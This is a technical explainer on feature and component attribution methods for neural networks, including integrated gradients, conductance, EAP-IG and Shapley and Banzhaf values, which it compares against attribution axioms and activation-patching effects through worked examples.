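Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same when a variable xᵢ is re-expressed as cxᵢ + d, with c not zero, and the baseline and function are adjusted to match. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example that temperature should receive the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose a model's output is twice the Celsius temperature. At 10°C, the gradient times the value is 2 × 10 = 20. In Fahrenheit, the gradient is about 1.11 and the value is 50, so the product is about 55.6. Multiplying the gradient by the change from a baseline of 0°C, or 32°F, gives 20 on both scales.

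The axiom also matters inside a network. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. The neuron's activation becomes ten times as large, and the gradient with respect to that activation becomes a tenth as large. This rescaling can change a ranking of neurons by gradient alone, but it doesn't affect a ranking by the gradient times the change in activation.

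Demand monotonicity requires that if a function never decreases as xᵢ rises, then raising xᵢ with everything else fixed must not lower aᵢ. Without this rule, a user could reduce their bill by demanding more. Integrated gradients violates it for the function min(x₁, x₂) because, with a baseline of zero, it assigns the whole output to the smaller variable. If x₂ is 3, raising x₁ from 1 to 5 increases the output from 1 to 3 but lowers x₁'s score from 1 to 0. For the same change, the Shapley value raises x₁'s score from 0.5 to 1.5.

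Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the variables' values when F depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero. Mirman, Tauman and Zang give the example of red and blue cars, which should have the same price if the cost of making them depends only on the total number of cars.

The Shapley value violates proportionality. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function (x₁ + x₂)³ with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, for an output of 216. Proportional scores would be 180 and 36, which integrated gradients gives. If x₁ is added first, the output increases by 125 for x₁ and 91 for x₂. If x₂ is added first, it increases by 1 for x₂ and 215 for x₁. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 170 for x₁ and 46 for x₂.

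Heads in the same layer of a transformer are roughly like the cars, since later layers receive the sum of their outputs through the residual stream. But most functions don't depend on a simple sum. Sun and Sundararajan report Friedman and Moulin's objection that such an axiom is unnatural because it covers only some of the possible cases.

No method can satisfy every axiom on the list. Friedman and Moulin found that a method satisfying additivity and the dummy axiom cannot satisfy both demand monotonicity and average-cost pricing, the economic form of proportionality. Choosing between the Shapley value and integrated gradients therefore involves deciding which of these two properties matters more.

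### Networks with different insides

Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give the same scores for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it on the grounds that input attribution is meant to assign credit for the output to the input features. Training can reach different weights that compute the same function, and they also argue that such differences shouldn't affect the scores.

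Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value one layer at a time, violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the product x₁x₂x₃, where each variable goes from 0 to 1. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, the scores are ¼, ¼ and ½. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, they are ½, ¼ and ¼. Applying the Shapley value to the whole function gives each variable ⅓. The halving rule in relevance patching also violates the axiom, because it halves a variable's score at every multiplication between the variable and the output.

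For internal components, the axiom has no direct meaning. Two networks that compute the same function have the same input features, but they may have different numbers of neurons, with no correspondence between them. Even when the neurons do correspond, equal scores can be wrong. Suppose two networks each have two hidden neurons, both of which output ReLU(x):

- Network 1 outputs 2h₁ + 0h₂.
- Network 2 outputs h₁ + h₂.

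Here h₁ and h₂ are the neurons' activations, and both networks output 2ReLU(x). At x = 1, setting h₁ to zero lowers the output by 2 in network 1 and by 1 in network 2. Setting h₂ to zero has no effect in network 1 and lowers the output by 1 in network 2. A method that gave each neuron the same score in both networks would misstate these effects in at least one of them.

A narrower version of the axiom does make sense for components. If the experimenter cuts the network at one layer, the activations there become the inputs to the rest of the computation. The scores should then depend on the function from those activations to the metric, not on how the later layers compute it. Attribution patching satisfies this version. Relevance patching violates it because of the halving rule, and GradDrop violates it because its scores depend on how the later computation is divided into layers.

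### Gradients and single patches against the list

The table shows how the axioms apply to attribution patching with the clean gradient and to the exact noising effect. The corrupted values are the baseline, and the variables are input features or activations at a single layer.

| Axiom | Attribution patching | Exact noising effect |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Fails | Fails |
| Sensitivity(a) | Fails | Holds |
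| Dummy | Holds | Holds |
| Linearity | Holds | Holds |
| Symmetry | Holds | Holds |
| Implementation invariance (input features) | Holds | Holds |
| Affine scale invariance | Holds | Holds |
| Demand monotonicity | Fails | Holds |
| Proportionality | Holds | Fails |

Saturation causes attribution patching to fail demand monotonicity as well as Sensitivity(a). For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with a baseline of 0, raising x from 0.5 to 2 increases the output from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the score from 0.5 to 0. If attribution patching used the gradient from the corrupted run, it would satisfy demand monotonicity, because the slope would not depend on x. It would still fail Sensitivity(a) for functions that are flat at the baseline.

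The noising effect satisfies Sensitivity(a) because, when the input differs from the baseline in only one variable, noising that variable produces the baseline. It fails proportionality for (x₁ + x₂)³, where noising the values 5 and 1 gives effects of 215 and 91, which are not in the ratio 5 to 1.

The noising effect also fails completeness. The two effects add up to 0 in OR and 2 in AND, while the output changes by 1 in both. Each effect still correctly measures what happens when one variable is corrupted. A score must satisfy completeness to divide a fixed total but not to predict the result of a single patch, and these two aims can conflict. Attribution patching's failure of Sensitivity(a) is more serious for an experimenter who wants to predict a patch's result, because it produces false negatives.

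## Integrated gradients and the choice of path

Attribution patching fails Sensitivity(a) and completeness because it takes the gradient at a single point. Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of variable i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

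α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of F with respect to xᵢ at each point on the line. The integral is the average of those slopes, so the score is the change in the variable times the average slope. In the saturation example, where x goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the true effect.

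### Proof of completeness

Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

h′(α) = (x₁ − x₁′) ∂F/∂x₁ + … + (xₙ − xₙ′) ∂F/∂xₙ

with all the slopes taken at the point α. Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Each term on the right becomes the score of one variable. The scores therefore add up to the change in the output.

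The proof still works for ReLU networks if the line crosses kinks only at isolated points, since a few missing slopes don't affect an integral. If the line runs along a kink, the slopes on that stretch are undefined, so the scores are too.

The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). Along this line, the OR function has a slope of 1 in each variable until α reaches ½, and 0 after that. The AND function has a slope of 0 in each variable until α reaches ½, and 1 after that. The average slope is therefore ½, so both variables score ½ in both functions.

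These scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but unlike the noising and denoising effects, they are the same for redundancy and conjunction. An experimenter who sees two scores of ½ can't tell whether corrupting one component would do nothing or destroy the behaviour.

### Other paths

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the actual value. Let γ(α) be any smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The corresponding path method gives variable i the score

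∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) × dγᵢ/dα dα

The second factor is the speed at which variable i changes along the path, so each slope is weighted by that speed. On the straight line, the speed is constant and equals xᵢ − xᵢ′, which gives the earlier formula. The same proof of completeness works for every path, but the individual scores depend on which path is chosen.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | OR: scores of x and y | AND: scores of x and y |
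|---|---|---|
| x moves first, then y | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Straight line | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Curve y = x² | 0.618 and 0.382 | 0.382 and 0.618 |
| y moves first, then x | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

On the curve, x + y reaches 1 when x is 0.618 and y is 0.382. Each variable's score for OR is the distance it has moved by that point, and its score for AND is the distance it has left to move.

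Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and gives interchangeable variables equal scores. They also claim that the axioms single out path methods, and the straight line among them, but these claims hold only under further conditions.

### The number of steps

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line, such as α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. With five of these points, each variable in the OR function gets a score of 0.4, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1. The total is 0.9 with 20 points and 0.98 with 100. With one point, the method uses only the gradient at the actual value, which is attribution patching with the clean gradient.

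Sundararajan and colleagues say the method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations. By completeness, the scores should sum to F(x) − F(x′), so a sum far from this shows that the experimenter needs more points. A correct sum is weaker evidence that there are enough points, since errors in different scores can cancel.

### The baseline

The factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ means that a variable equal to its baseline always scores zero. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this is a problem if the network recognises a blackbird by its black pixels.

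Suppose the output is 1 − p, where p is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose also that the input pixel is black, so the output is 1. With a black baseline, nothing changes along the path, so the pixel's score is 0. With a white baseline, the pixel's brightness changes by −1 and the slope is −1, so its score is 1.

One remedy is to average the scores from a black and a white baseline, which gives ½ here. Another is to average over baselines drawn from the training images. The scores then add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines, so each score measures a contribution relative to that average.

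In patching experiments, the corrupted run is the baseline, and the scores add up to the difference in output between the two runs. Patching a component that has the same activation in both runs has no effect, and its score is also zero if its activation follows a straight line from one run to the other.

### Moving one component

Suppose an experimenter moves one component's activation from its corrupted to its clean value, and lets the later layers recompute at each point. The metric is then a function M(a) of that activation alone. Applying the proof of completeness to M shows that the component's score is exactly

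M(clean activation) − M(corrupted activation)

This is the effect that exact patching measures. It is the noising effect if the rest of the network starts from the clean input, and the denoising effect if the rest starts from the corrupted input. For x in the OR function, the slope all along the line is 0 when y is 1 and 1 when y is 0, so the scores are 0 and 1, the same as the two patching effects.

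Zhang and Wang use this version of integrated gradients as the upper limit on accuracy in their comparisons. Integrating along a path for one component at a time has no practical advantage, because one patched forward pass gives the same quantity exactly.

Moving many components at once reduces the number of passes, which then depends only on the number of steps. But the scores then divide a joint effect among the components. In OR, moving x and y together changes the output by 1, and each variable's share is ½, which is neither its noising nor its denoising effect. Taking more steps makes the shares more accurate but doesn't bring them closer to the individual effects.

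### When scores add up inside a network

For internal components, completeness requires that every route from the input to the output pass through the chosen set of components, and that no member of the set depend on another. The metric is then a function of the set's activations, and the proof applies to that function.

If the set of components leaves out a route to the metric, their scores add up to less than the change in the metric. Suppose the metric is the sum of a head's output and a residual stream that bypasses the head, and both go from 0 to 1. The metric rises by 2, but if the set contains only the head, the total score is 1. The total can also be too large if one component feeds another. Suppose a second neuron copies the first, the metric is the copy, and the first neuron goes from 0 to 1. Both neurons score 1, so the total is 2, but the metric rises by 1.

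In a transformer, the whole residual stream between two layers, taken at all token positions, meets the requirement, but the heads in one layer don't, because the residual stream carries information past them.

A method must also weight the gradients by the actual movement of each activation, because hidden activations usually follow curves when the input moves in a straight line. If it ignores this, it can lose completeness even if it scores a suitable set of components.

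To compare methods, suppose a network has one input t, which goes from 0 to 1. Its only hidden layer has two neurons with activations x = t and y = t², and the metric is either the OR or the AND of the two. The metric rises by 1 in both cases.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons with a measure called conductance. They move the input along a straight line and measure how much of each input's attribution flows through a neuron. For a neuron with activation h, the total is

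Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h × ∂h/∂xᵢ dα

Calculating the slope of every neuron with respect to every input was slow, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the need for those slopes. By the chain rule, the sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂h/∂xᵢ over all inputs is the speed at which h changes along the path. It follows that

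Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h × dh/dα dα

Conductance is a path method on the hidden layer, where the path is the one the activations follow as the input moves. Multiplying the output's gradient with respect to a neuron's activation at each step by the change in that activation since the previous step, then summing the products, approximates the neuron's conductance.

In the example network, the activations follow the curve y = x². Conductance gives scores of 0.618 and 0.382 in OR, and 0.382 and 0.618 in AND. The two scores sum to 1 in both cases. Conductance is complete for any hidden layer that no connection bypasses.

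Weighting by movement also gives the scores the right sign. An earlier measure, internal influence, averages the gradient along the path without this weighting. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example in which a neuron's activation goes from 0 to −1 and the output equals the activation. Internal influence gives the neuron a score of +1, while conductance gives it −1, which matches the change in the output.

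The path can also make conductance differ sharply from a patching effect, because a neuron's activation may rise and then fall back to its starting value as the input moves. Lundstrom and colleagues consider the product of two variables on a path that starts at (0, 0), passes through (0, 1) and (1, 1), and ends at (1, 0). The first variable scores 1 and the second scores −1. If the variables are neurons, the second has the same activation at both ends, so patching it would have no effect. The output is also 0 at both ends. Both scores come from changes along the path, which a comparison of the clean and corrupted runs doesn't include.

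Conductance is a sum over input features, and its separate terms also show which part of the input a neuron's contribution came from. For a photograph of two traffic lights, Lundstrom and colleagues ranked the neurons in one layer by the attribution that came from the right-hand light. Setting the top 1% to zero moved the pixel attributions to the left-hand light and raised the network's confidence from 0.981 to 0.996. Setting the top 1% by total conductance to zero instead scattered the attributions and lowered the confidence to 0.939.

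### Straight lines in activation space

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, move the activations themselves in a straight line. Their components are learned features in Pythia-70M, together with error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. For one part of the network at a time, such as the output of one feed-forward block, they:

1. Run the model on the clean input, but set the activations to a mixture of their clean and corrupted values.
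2. Record the gradient of the metric with respect to each activation.
3. Repeat this for ten mixtures and average the gradients.
4. Multiply the average gradient by the total change in each activation.

Multiplying by the total change is correct here because each activation changes at a constant rate. In the example network, both neurons score ½ in both functions.

The scores for one part of the network add up to the joint effect of replacing all of its activations in the clean run, provided the error terms are included and there are enough integration steps. That effect equals the whole difference between the clean and corrupted runs only if nothing bypasses that part. The two are equal for the residual stream between two layers, but not for the output of a feed-forward block.

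Components can move together only if none depends on another. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the procedure for each stage of the network, and the amount of computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues accepted the extra computation because their model was small and attribution patching underestimated effects in the model's earliest layers.

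### EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, wanted to score connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, scores a connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. EAP-IG replaces that gradient with an average:

1. Mix the clean and corrupted token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the start of the model, in five different proportions.
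2. Run the model on each mixture and record the gradient at the input of the receiving component.
3. Average the five gradients and multiply by the total change in the sending component's output.

All the connections share the same five forward and backward passes, plus the passes needed to store the clean and corrupted activations, so the number of passes doesn't grow with depth as it does in Marks and colleagues' method. EAP-IG also works with metrics that ordinary EAP can't use, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. The divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and EAP gives every connection a score of zero. The gradients that EAP-IG takes on the mixed inputs are generally not zero.

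Like conductance, EAP-IG moves the input, but it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, whereas conductance weights each gradient by the change at that step. In the example network, the neurons' EAP-IG scores don't add up to the change in the metric.

| Method | What moves in a straight line | OR: scores of x and y | AND: scores of x and y | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
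| Conductance | Input | 0.618 and 0.382 | 0.382 and 0.618 | 1 and 1 |
| Layer-wise integration | Activations in the layer | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| EAP-IG weighting | Input | 0.618 and 0.618 | 0.382 and 0.382 | 1.236 and 0.764 |

In OR, the gradient is 1 for the first 61.8% of the path. EAP-IG's weighting credits y with the full 61.8%, although y has covered only 38.2% of its distance by then. The weighting is exact when the activations move at a constant speed, as the embeddings do, but not in general. Even with correct weights, the scores for all 32,491 connections wouldn't add up to the change in the metric, because many lie one after another on the same route.

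Later papers sometimes describe the EAP-IG path differently from the original. Hanna and colleagues move only the embeddings and recompute the activations from them, but Zhang and Wang write that EAP-IG moves every component's activation at once. The difference affects how to interpret the scores, because moving all the activations along straight lines can put the network in states that no mixture of the embeddings would produce.

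EAP-IG can still be useful when it fails completeness, because its purpose is to choose connections for a circuit, which takes a good ranking but not a correct total. On three tasks, Hanna and colleagues found that using three steps gave circuits about as faithful as using more. They also tried averaging only the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs, and EAP-IG did better than this on only one of six tasks. Much of its advantage over EAP may therefore come from using gradients away from the clean run, rather than from following a path accurately.

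### Flat regions and adaptive paths

Much of a straight path can lie in flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that these regions covered the first and last fifths of the path for one connection in GPT-2 small on the name task. They argue that points in these regions make the scores unreliable.

Their method, EAP-GP, chooses a path that depends on the model. It starts at the clean activation and repeats the following steps:

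1. Measure the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation.
2. Find the direction in which changing the activation reduces this distance fastest.
3. Move one unit in that direction.

The score is the average gradient at the resulting points times the total difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

The argument against flat regions applies only when the integral is sampled coarsely. Where the output doesn't change, a gradient of zero is the correct contribution. Half the path is flat for both OR and AND, and integrated gradients still gives the right totals. But if two of only five sample points fall in flat regions, just three represent the rest of the path, so choosing points where the output changes could help.

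The adaptive path also has weaknesses. Each step has length 1 whether the two activations are 0.5 or 50 units apart, so the path may not end at the corrupted activation. The score multiplies the average gradient by the total difference even though the path isn't straight, so completeness fails in general. If the gradient at the starting point is zero, as it is at x = 2 in the saturation example, the direction is undefined and the path can't begin. Real gradients are rarely exactly zero, though, and the method takes a full step even when the gradient is tiny.

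EAP-GP is therefore better seen as a way of sampling gradients than as a more accurate integral. The argument for using it depends on the circuits it finds, for which Zhang and colleagues report gains in faithfulness of up to 17.7%.

### Abrupt changes in the scores

Small changes to an input can change its integrated gradients scores a great deal. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that integrated gradients can fail to be Lipschitz continuous when the network contains ReLU or maximum functions, even though such networks are Lipschitz continuous themselves.

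Their example is F(y₁, y₂) = |y₁ − y₂|, with a baseline of (0, 0). At (1, 1.01), the second variable is larger all along the path, so F's slopes are −1 and 1 and the scores are −1 and 1.01. At (1, 0.99), the first variable is larger all along the path, and the scores are 1 and −0.99. The output is 0.01 at both inputs, but the first variable's score jumps by 2, and moving the two inputs closer together doesn't shrink the jump.

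The jump occurs because the path runs alongside a kink for its whole length, so a slight change in direction moves the entire path to the other side. In OR and AND, the path only crosses the kink, so a small change in the input moves the crossing point slightly.

For smooth functions, Lundstrom and colleagues proved a limit. Suppose the slope for variable i is never larger than M in absolute value, the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the variable ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ. When the input moves by some distance, the score changes by at most

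(M + |bᵢ − aᵢ| × L/2) × that distance

The first term comes from the change in xᵢ − xᵢ′. The second comes from the change in the average slope. It contains ½ because the baseline stays fixed, so points on the path move, on average, half as far as the input.

Most modern language models are smooth, so their scores don't jump, but the limit on how much the scores can change may be too large to be useful. For example, replacing |y₁ − y₂| with the smooth function √((y₁ − y₂)² + 0.0001) makes L equal to 200. If the variables range from 0 to 2, the limit is about 201 times the distance the input moves, which allows a score to change by 2 when the input moves by 0.01.

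Exact patching is more stable, because a patching effect is the difference between two outputs and can't jump unless one of them does. In Lundstrom and colleagues' example, noising the first variable has an effect of −1 at (1, 1.01) and −0.98 at (1, 0.99). When a component's integrated-gradients score changes sign between nearly identical prompts, patching the component on each prompt can show whether its effect changed too.

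## Shapley values as averages of intervention effects

A single patch measures a component's effect while every other component is clean, or while every other component is corrupted. The Shapley value also averages over the cases in between. Take n components at the same depth, and suppose that nothing bypasses them. Let v(S) be the metric when the components in a subset S have their clean activations and the rest have their corrupted ones. The Shapley value of component i is

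φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of components in S.

Suppose we start with every component corrupted and switch them to clean one at a time. The Shapley value of i is also the average change in the metric when we switch i, taken over all n! possible orders. The two forms agree because |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! is the number of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

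Both v(S) and v(S with i added) are outputs of the real network with some activations replaced, so every term is the measured result of a joint intervention. The term is i's denoising effect when S is empty and i's noising effect when S contains all the other components. These two terms each have weight 1/n.

In the OR function, switching the first variable produces the whole change in the output, and in AND, switching the second does. Each variable comes first in half the orders, so both variables score ½ in both functions, as they do under integrated gradients.

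The definition needs more care when components are at different depths, because patching an early head changes the later ones. One option is to run the model on the clean input, corrupt the heads outside S, and let the heads in S recompute. The noising effect is then still one of the terms, but the term for an empty S is no longer exactly the denoising effect. The scores add up to the joint effect of noising every head.

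### One component against the rest of the model

Game theorists call the things being switched players. If the two players are one component and the rest of the model, they can be switched in only two orders. Switching the component first gives its denoising effect, and switching it second gives its noising effect. Its Shapley value is the mean of these two effects, which equals the denoising effect plus half the interaction. The table applies this to Vaidyanathan and colleagues' averages for four heads in GPT-2 small.

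| Head | Denoising | Noising | Two-player Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | 2.575 | 0.294 | 1.43 |
| L9H6 | 1.085 | −0.473 | 0.31 |
| L5H5 | 0.020 | 1.082 | 0.55 |
| L8H6 | −0.021 | 1.214 | 0.60 |

This score takes only two patched runs per component and rates all four heads as helpful, but it doesn't predict the result of either run. L9H6's score of 0.31 is the average of a helpful effect and a harmful one, so an experimenter who has measured both effects should report them.

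The two-player value can also differ from the value a component gets when every component is its own player. Suppose the metric is 1 when three components are all clean and 0 otherwise. Each component has a denoising effect of 0 and a noising effect of 1, so each scores ½ when played against the rest of the model, and the three scores total 1.5. With three separate players, each scores ⅓. The two calculations agree if components interact only in pairs, because both then give each member of a pair half of the interaction.

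### The multilinear extension

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended v from subsets to every point of a cube. Suppose component i is clean with probability pᵢ and corrupted otherwise, independently of the others. The expected metric is

V(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ v(S) × (product of pᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − pⱼ for j outside S)

with the sum over all subsets S. V is a straight-line function of each probability when the others are fixed. Its slope in pᵢ is therefore V with pᵢ = 1 minus V with pᵢ = 0, which is the expected effect of switching component i while the others are in random states.

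The slope equals the noising effect when every probability is 1 and the denoising effect when every probability is 0. Attribution patching also takes a slope at one of these two points, but it uses the slope of the network itself instead of the slope of V, so it only estimates the effect.

Owen's theorem states that the Shapley value is the integral of V's slope along the diagonal of the cube:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂pᵢ(t, …, t) dt

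To see why, let each component switch from corrupted to clean at a random time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. If i switches at time t, each other component has already switched with probability t, so the expected change in the metric is V's slope at (t, …, t). Averaging over t gives the average over orders. The result also follows algebraically. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the slope at (t, …, t) as a sum in which the term for S is multiplied by t^|S| (1 − t)^(n − 1 − |S|). Integrating that factor from 0 to 1 gives |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the weight in Shapley's formula.

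For OR, V is p + q − pq, and its slope in p is 1 − q. Along the diagonal, this slope falls steadily from 1 (the denoising effect) to 0 (the noising effect), so it averages ½. For AND, V is pq, and its slope in p is q, which rises from 0 to 1 along the diagonal.

### Mixtures and partly changed activations

Applying integrated gradients to V instead of the network gives the Shapley value. Halfway along its path, ordinary integrated gradients runs the network with every activation halfway between its corrupted and clean values. At the midpoint of the diagonal, the Shapley value instead averages over runs in which each activation is either clean or corrupted, with equal probability. The average activation is the same in both cases, but the metric may respond differently to a half-changed activation than to a mixture of unchanged and fully changed ones.

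Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree for all baselines and actual values only if the function is a sum of products of distinct variables, plus any functions of single variables. Spending, calculated as quantity times price times exchange rate, is such a function. In their example, spending rose by 86, and both methods attribute 8.58 of the increase to quantity, 62.33 to price and 15.08 to the exchange rate.

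The function min(x, y) isn't of this kind. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual values are (1, 3). On the straight line between them, x is always the smaller variable, so the output depends only on x. If the variables switch one at a time, the output stays at 0 until both have switched, as in AND.

| Score | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Noising effect | 1 | 1 |
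| Denoising effect | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the last two rows somewhat subjective, but it is less so for someone who wants to predict the effects of interventions. Setting y to its baseline removes the whole output, so y's score of 0 under integrated gradients is a false negative. The score is reasonable if the question is whether a slightly larger y would have raised the output.

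Splitting each variable's change into smaller steps turns one method into the other. If x moves in two steps of 0.5 and y in two steps of 1.5, and all orders of the four steps are equally likely, the Shapley scores become ⅔ for x and ⅓ for y. With more and smaller steps, almost every order gives a path close to the straight line, and the scores approach 1 for x and 0 for y.

Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that mixtures may be unlike anything the network saw in training. For example, a picture with half its pixels blacked out is stranger than a dimmed picture. The comparison is less clear for internal components, because every activation in a mixture occurred in one of the two runs, although the combination may be new, while a halfway activation may never occur.

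### What replaces a missing variable

The formula leaves open what v(S) does with the variables outside S. Sundararajan and Najmi compare three choices for input features:

- A fixed baseline sets the missing features to chosen values.
- A random baseline draws a whole example from the data, takes the missing features from it, and averages the output over many draws.
- The conditional expectation averages the output over the examples that share the known features.

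The table compares the three for their model that computes y² and ignores x, at the rare data point where x = y = 5. The fixed baseline is (1, 1).

| Value function | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0 | 24 |
| Random baseline | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional expectation | 11.25 | 11.25 |

Only the conditional expectation credits x, because it measures what an observer could learn about the output from x, even if the model never uses x.

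The main argument for the conditional expectation is that it keeps features consistent, whereas a random baseline can combine values that never occur together. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, cites researchers on both sides of this dispute and finds problems with both methods. In one example, a language model classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To measure the contribution of "plot", the conditional method keeps "is fun but" and fills in the other words with plausible ones. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but gave "practice is fun but brief" 51%. In this comparison "plot" seems to make the review much less negative, because the replacement word has a strong effect of its own.

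The conditional method also depends heavily on how often values repeat. If every feature value of an example is unique in the data, then any one feature identifies the example, and all features get equal scores regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise had this effect on their diabetes model. In another of their examples, the function is 100x + y and the data points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x is 1 increases the output but lowers y's score from 16.1 to −7.9, because x is always 1 when y is 0.

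A fixed baseline avoids these problems and lets the user choose the comparison. For a rejected loan application, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. But some problems have no obvious baseline, and for those they offer the random baseline. The random baseline and the conditional expectation agree if the features are independent.

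In patching experiments, a matched corrupted prompt is a fixed baseline, and resample ablation uses a random one. When resampling, the replaced activations can all come from one prompt or each from a different prompt. Suppose the metric is x₁x₂, the clean values are both 1, and in the data the two variables are either both 0 or both 1, equally often. The scores add up to 0.5 if the variables are replaced together, but to 0.75 if they are replaced independently, because half of the independent draws are combinations that never occur in the data. A conditional expectation suits neither experiment, since it could give a high score to a component that correlates with the metric without affecting it.

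### Sampling orders

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring the metric for every subset of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so this takes about 2 × 10⁴³ runs per prompt pair. Researchers therefore estimate the values from samples.

The simplest method is to draw random orders and average each component's changes. One order takes about n runs and gives one measurement for every component. The changes within an order add up to v(all) − v(none), so the estimates satisfy completeness however few orders the experimenter draws. The individual scores converge more slowly. In OR, each order gives a variable either 0 or 1, and the average over 100 orders has a standard deviation of 0.05. For the 144 heads, 100 orders take about 14,400 runs. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single order for a picture of 100 × 100 pixels takes 10,000 runs, far more than integrated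 gradients needs.

A second approach, Owen sampling, estimates the diagonal integral. It picks several values of t, draws random subsets that include each other component with probability t, and averages the effect of switching i. Liu and colleagues note that the original version is biased because it uses an evenly spaced grid for t, and that later versions remove the bias.

KernelSHAP, part of a widely used software package, uses regression to fit an additive model, in which each component contributes a fixed amount, to the measured values of v(S). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a full proof that the Shapley values are the unique solution when the regression covers all subsets with the right weights. In practice KernelSHAP samples the subsets, and Liu and colleagues describe it as slow and high in variance.

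### Random subsets and the Banzhaf value

Kramár and colleagues tested an estimator called subsampling, which needs less compute. In each run they corrupt a random subset of components, including each one with probability p. A component's score is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't, so every run contributes to every component's score. Each run can also use a new prompt pair, so the method averages over prompts without extra compute.

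They intended subsampling to estimate the noising effect, and proved that the estimate is unbiased if components don't interact. If components interact in pairs, the expected error is p times the sum of the component's interactions with the others. In terms of the multilinear extension, the expected score is the size of V's slope at the point where every component is clean with probability 1 − p. For x in OR, corrupting x matters only if y is corrupted too, so the expected score is p. For x in AND, it is 1 − p. The expected score is therefore close to the noising effect when p is small, and close to the denoising effect when p is near 1.

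*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) calls this slope the weighted Banzhaf value and shows that it is also the component's coefficient in the best linear approximation to v when each subset is weighted by its probability. At p = ½, all subsets are equally likely and the slope is the ordinary Banzhaf value. Averaging the slope over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, so an experimenter could estimate Shapley values by repeating the subsampling at several values of p and averaging the scores.

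The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every subset, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size. In a model with 144 heads, about 95% of subsets contain between 60 and 84 heads, so the Banzhaf value mostly measures a head's effect when about half the heads are corrupted. The two values differ greatly when many components are redundant or when many are needed together.

| Ten components | Noising | Denoising | Shapley | Banzhaf |
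|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| All ten are needed | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

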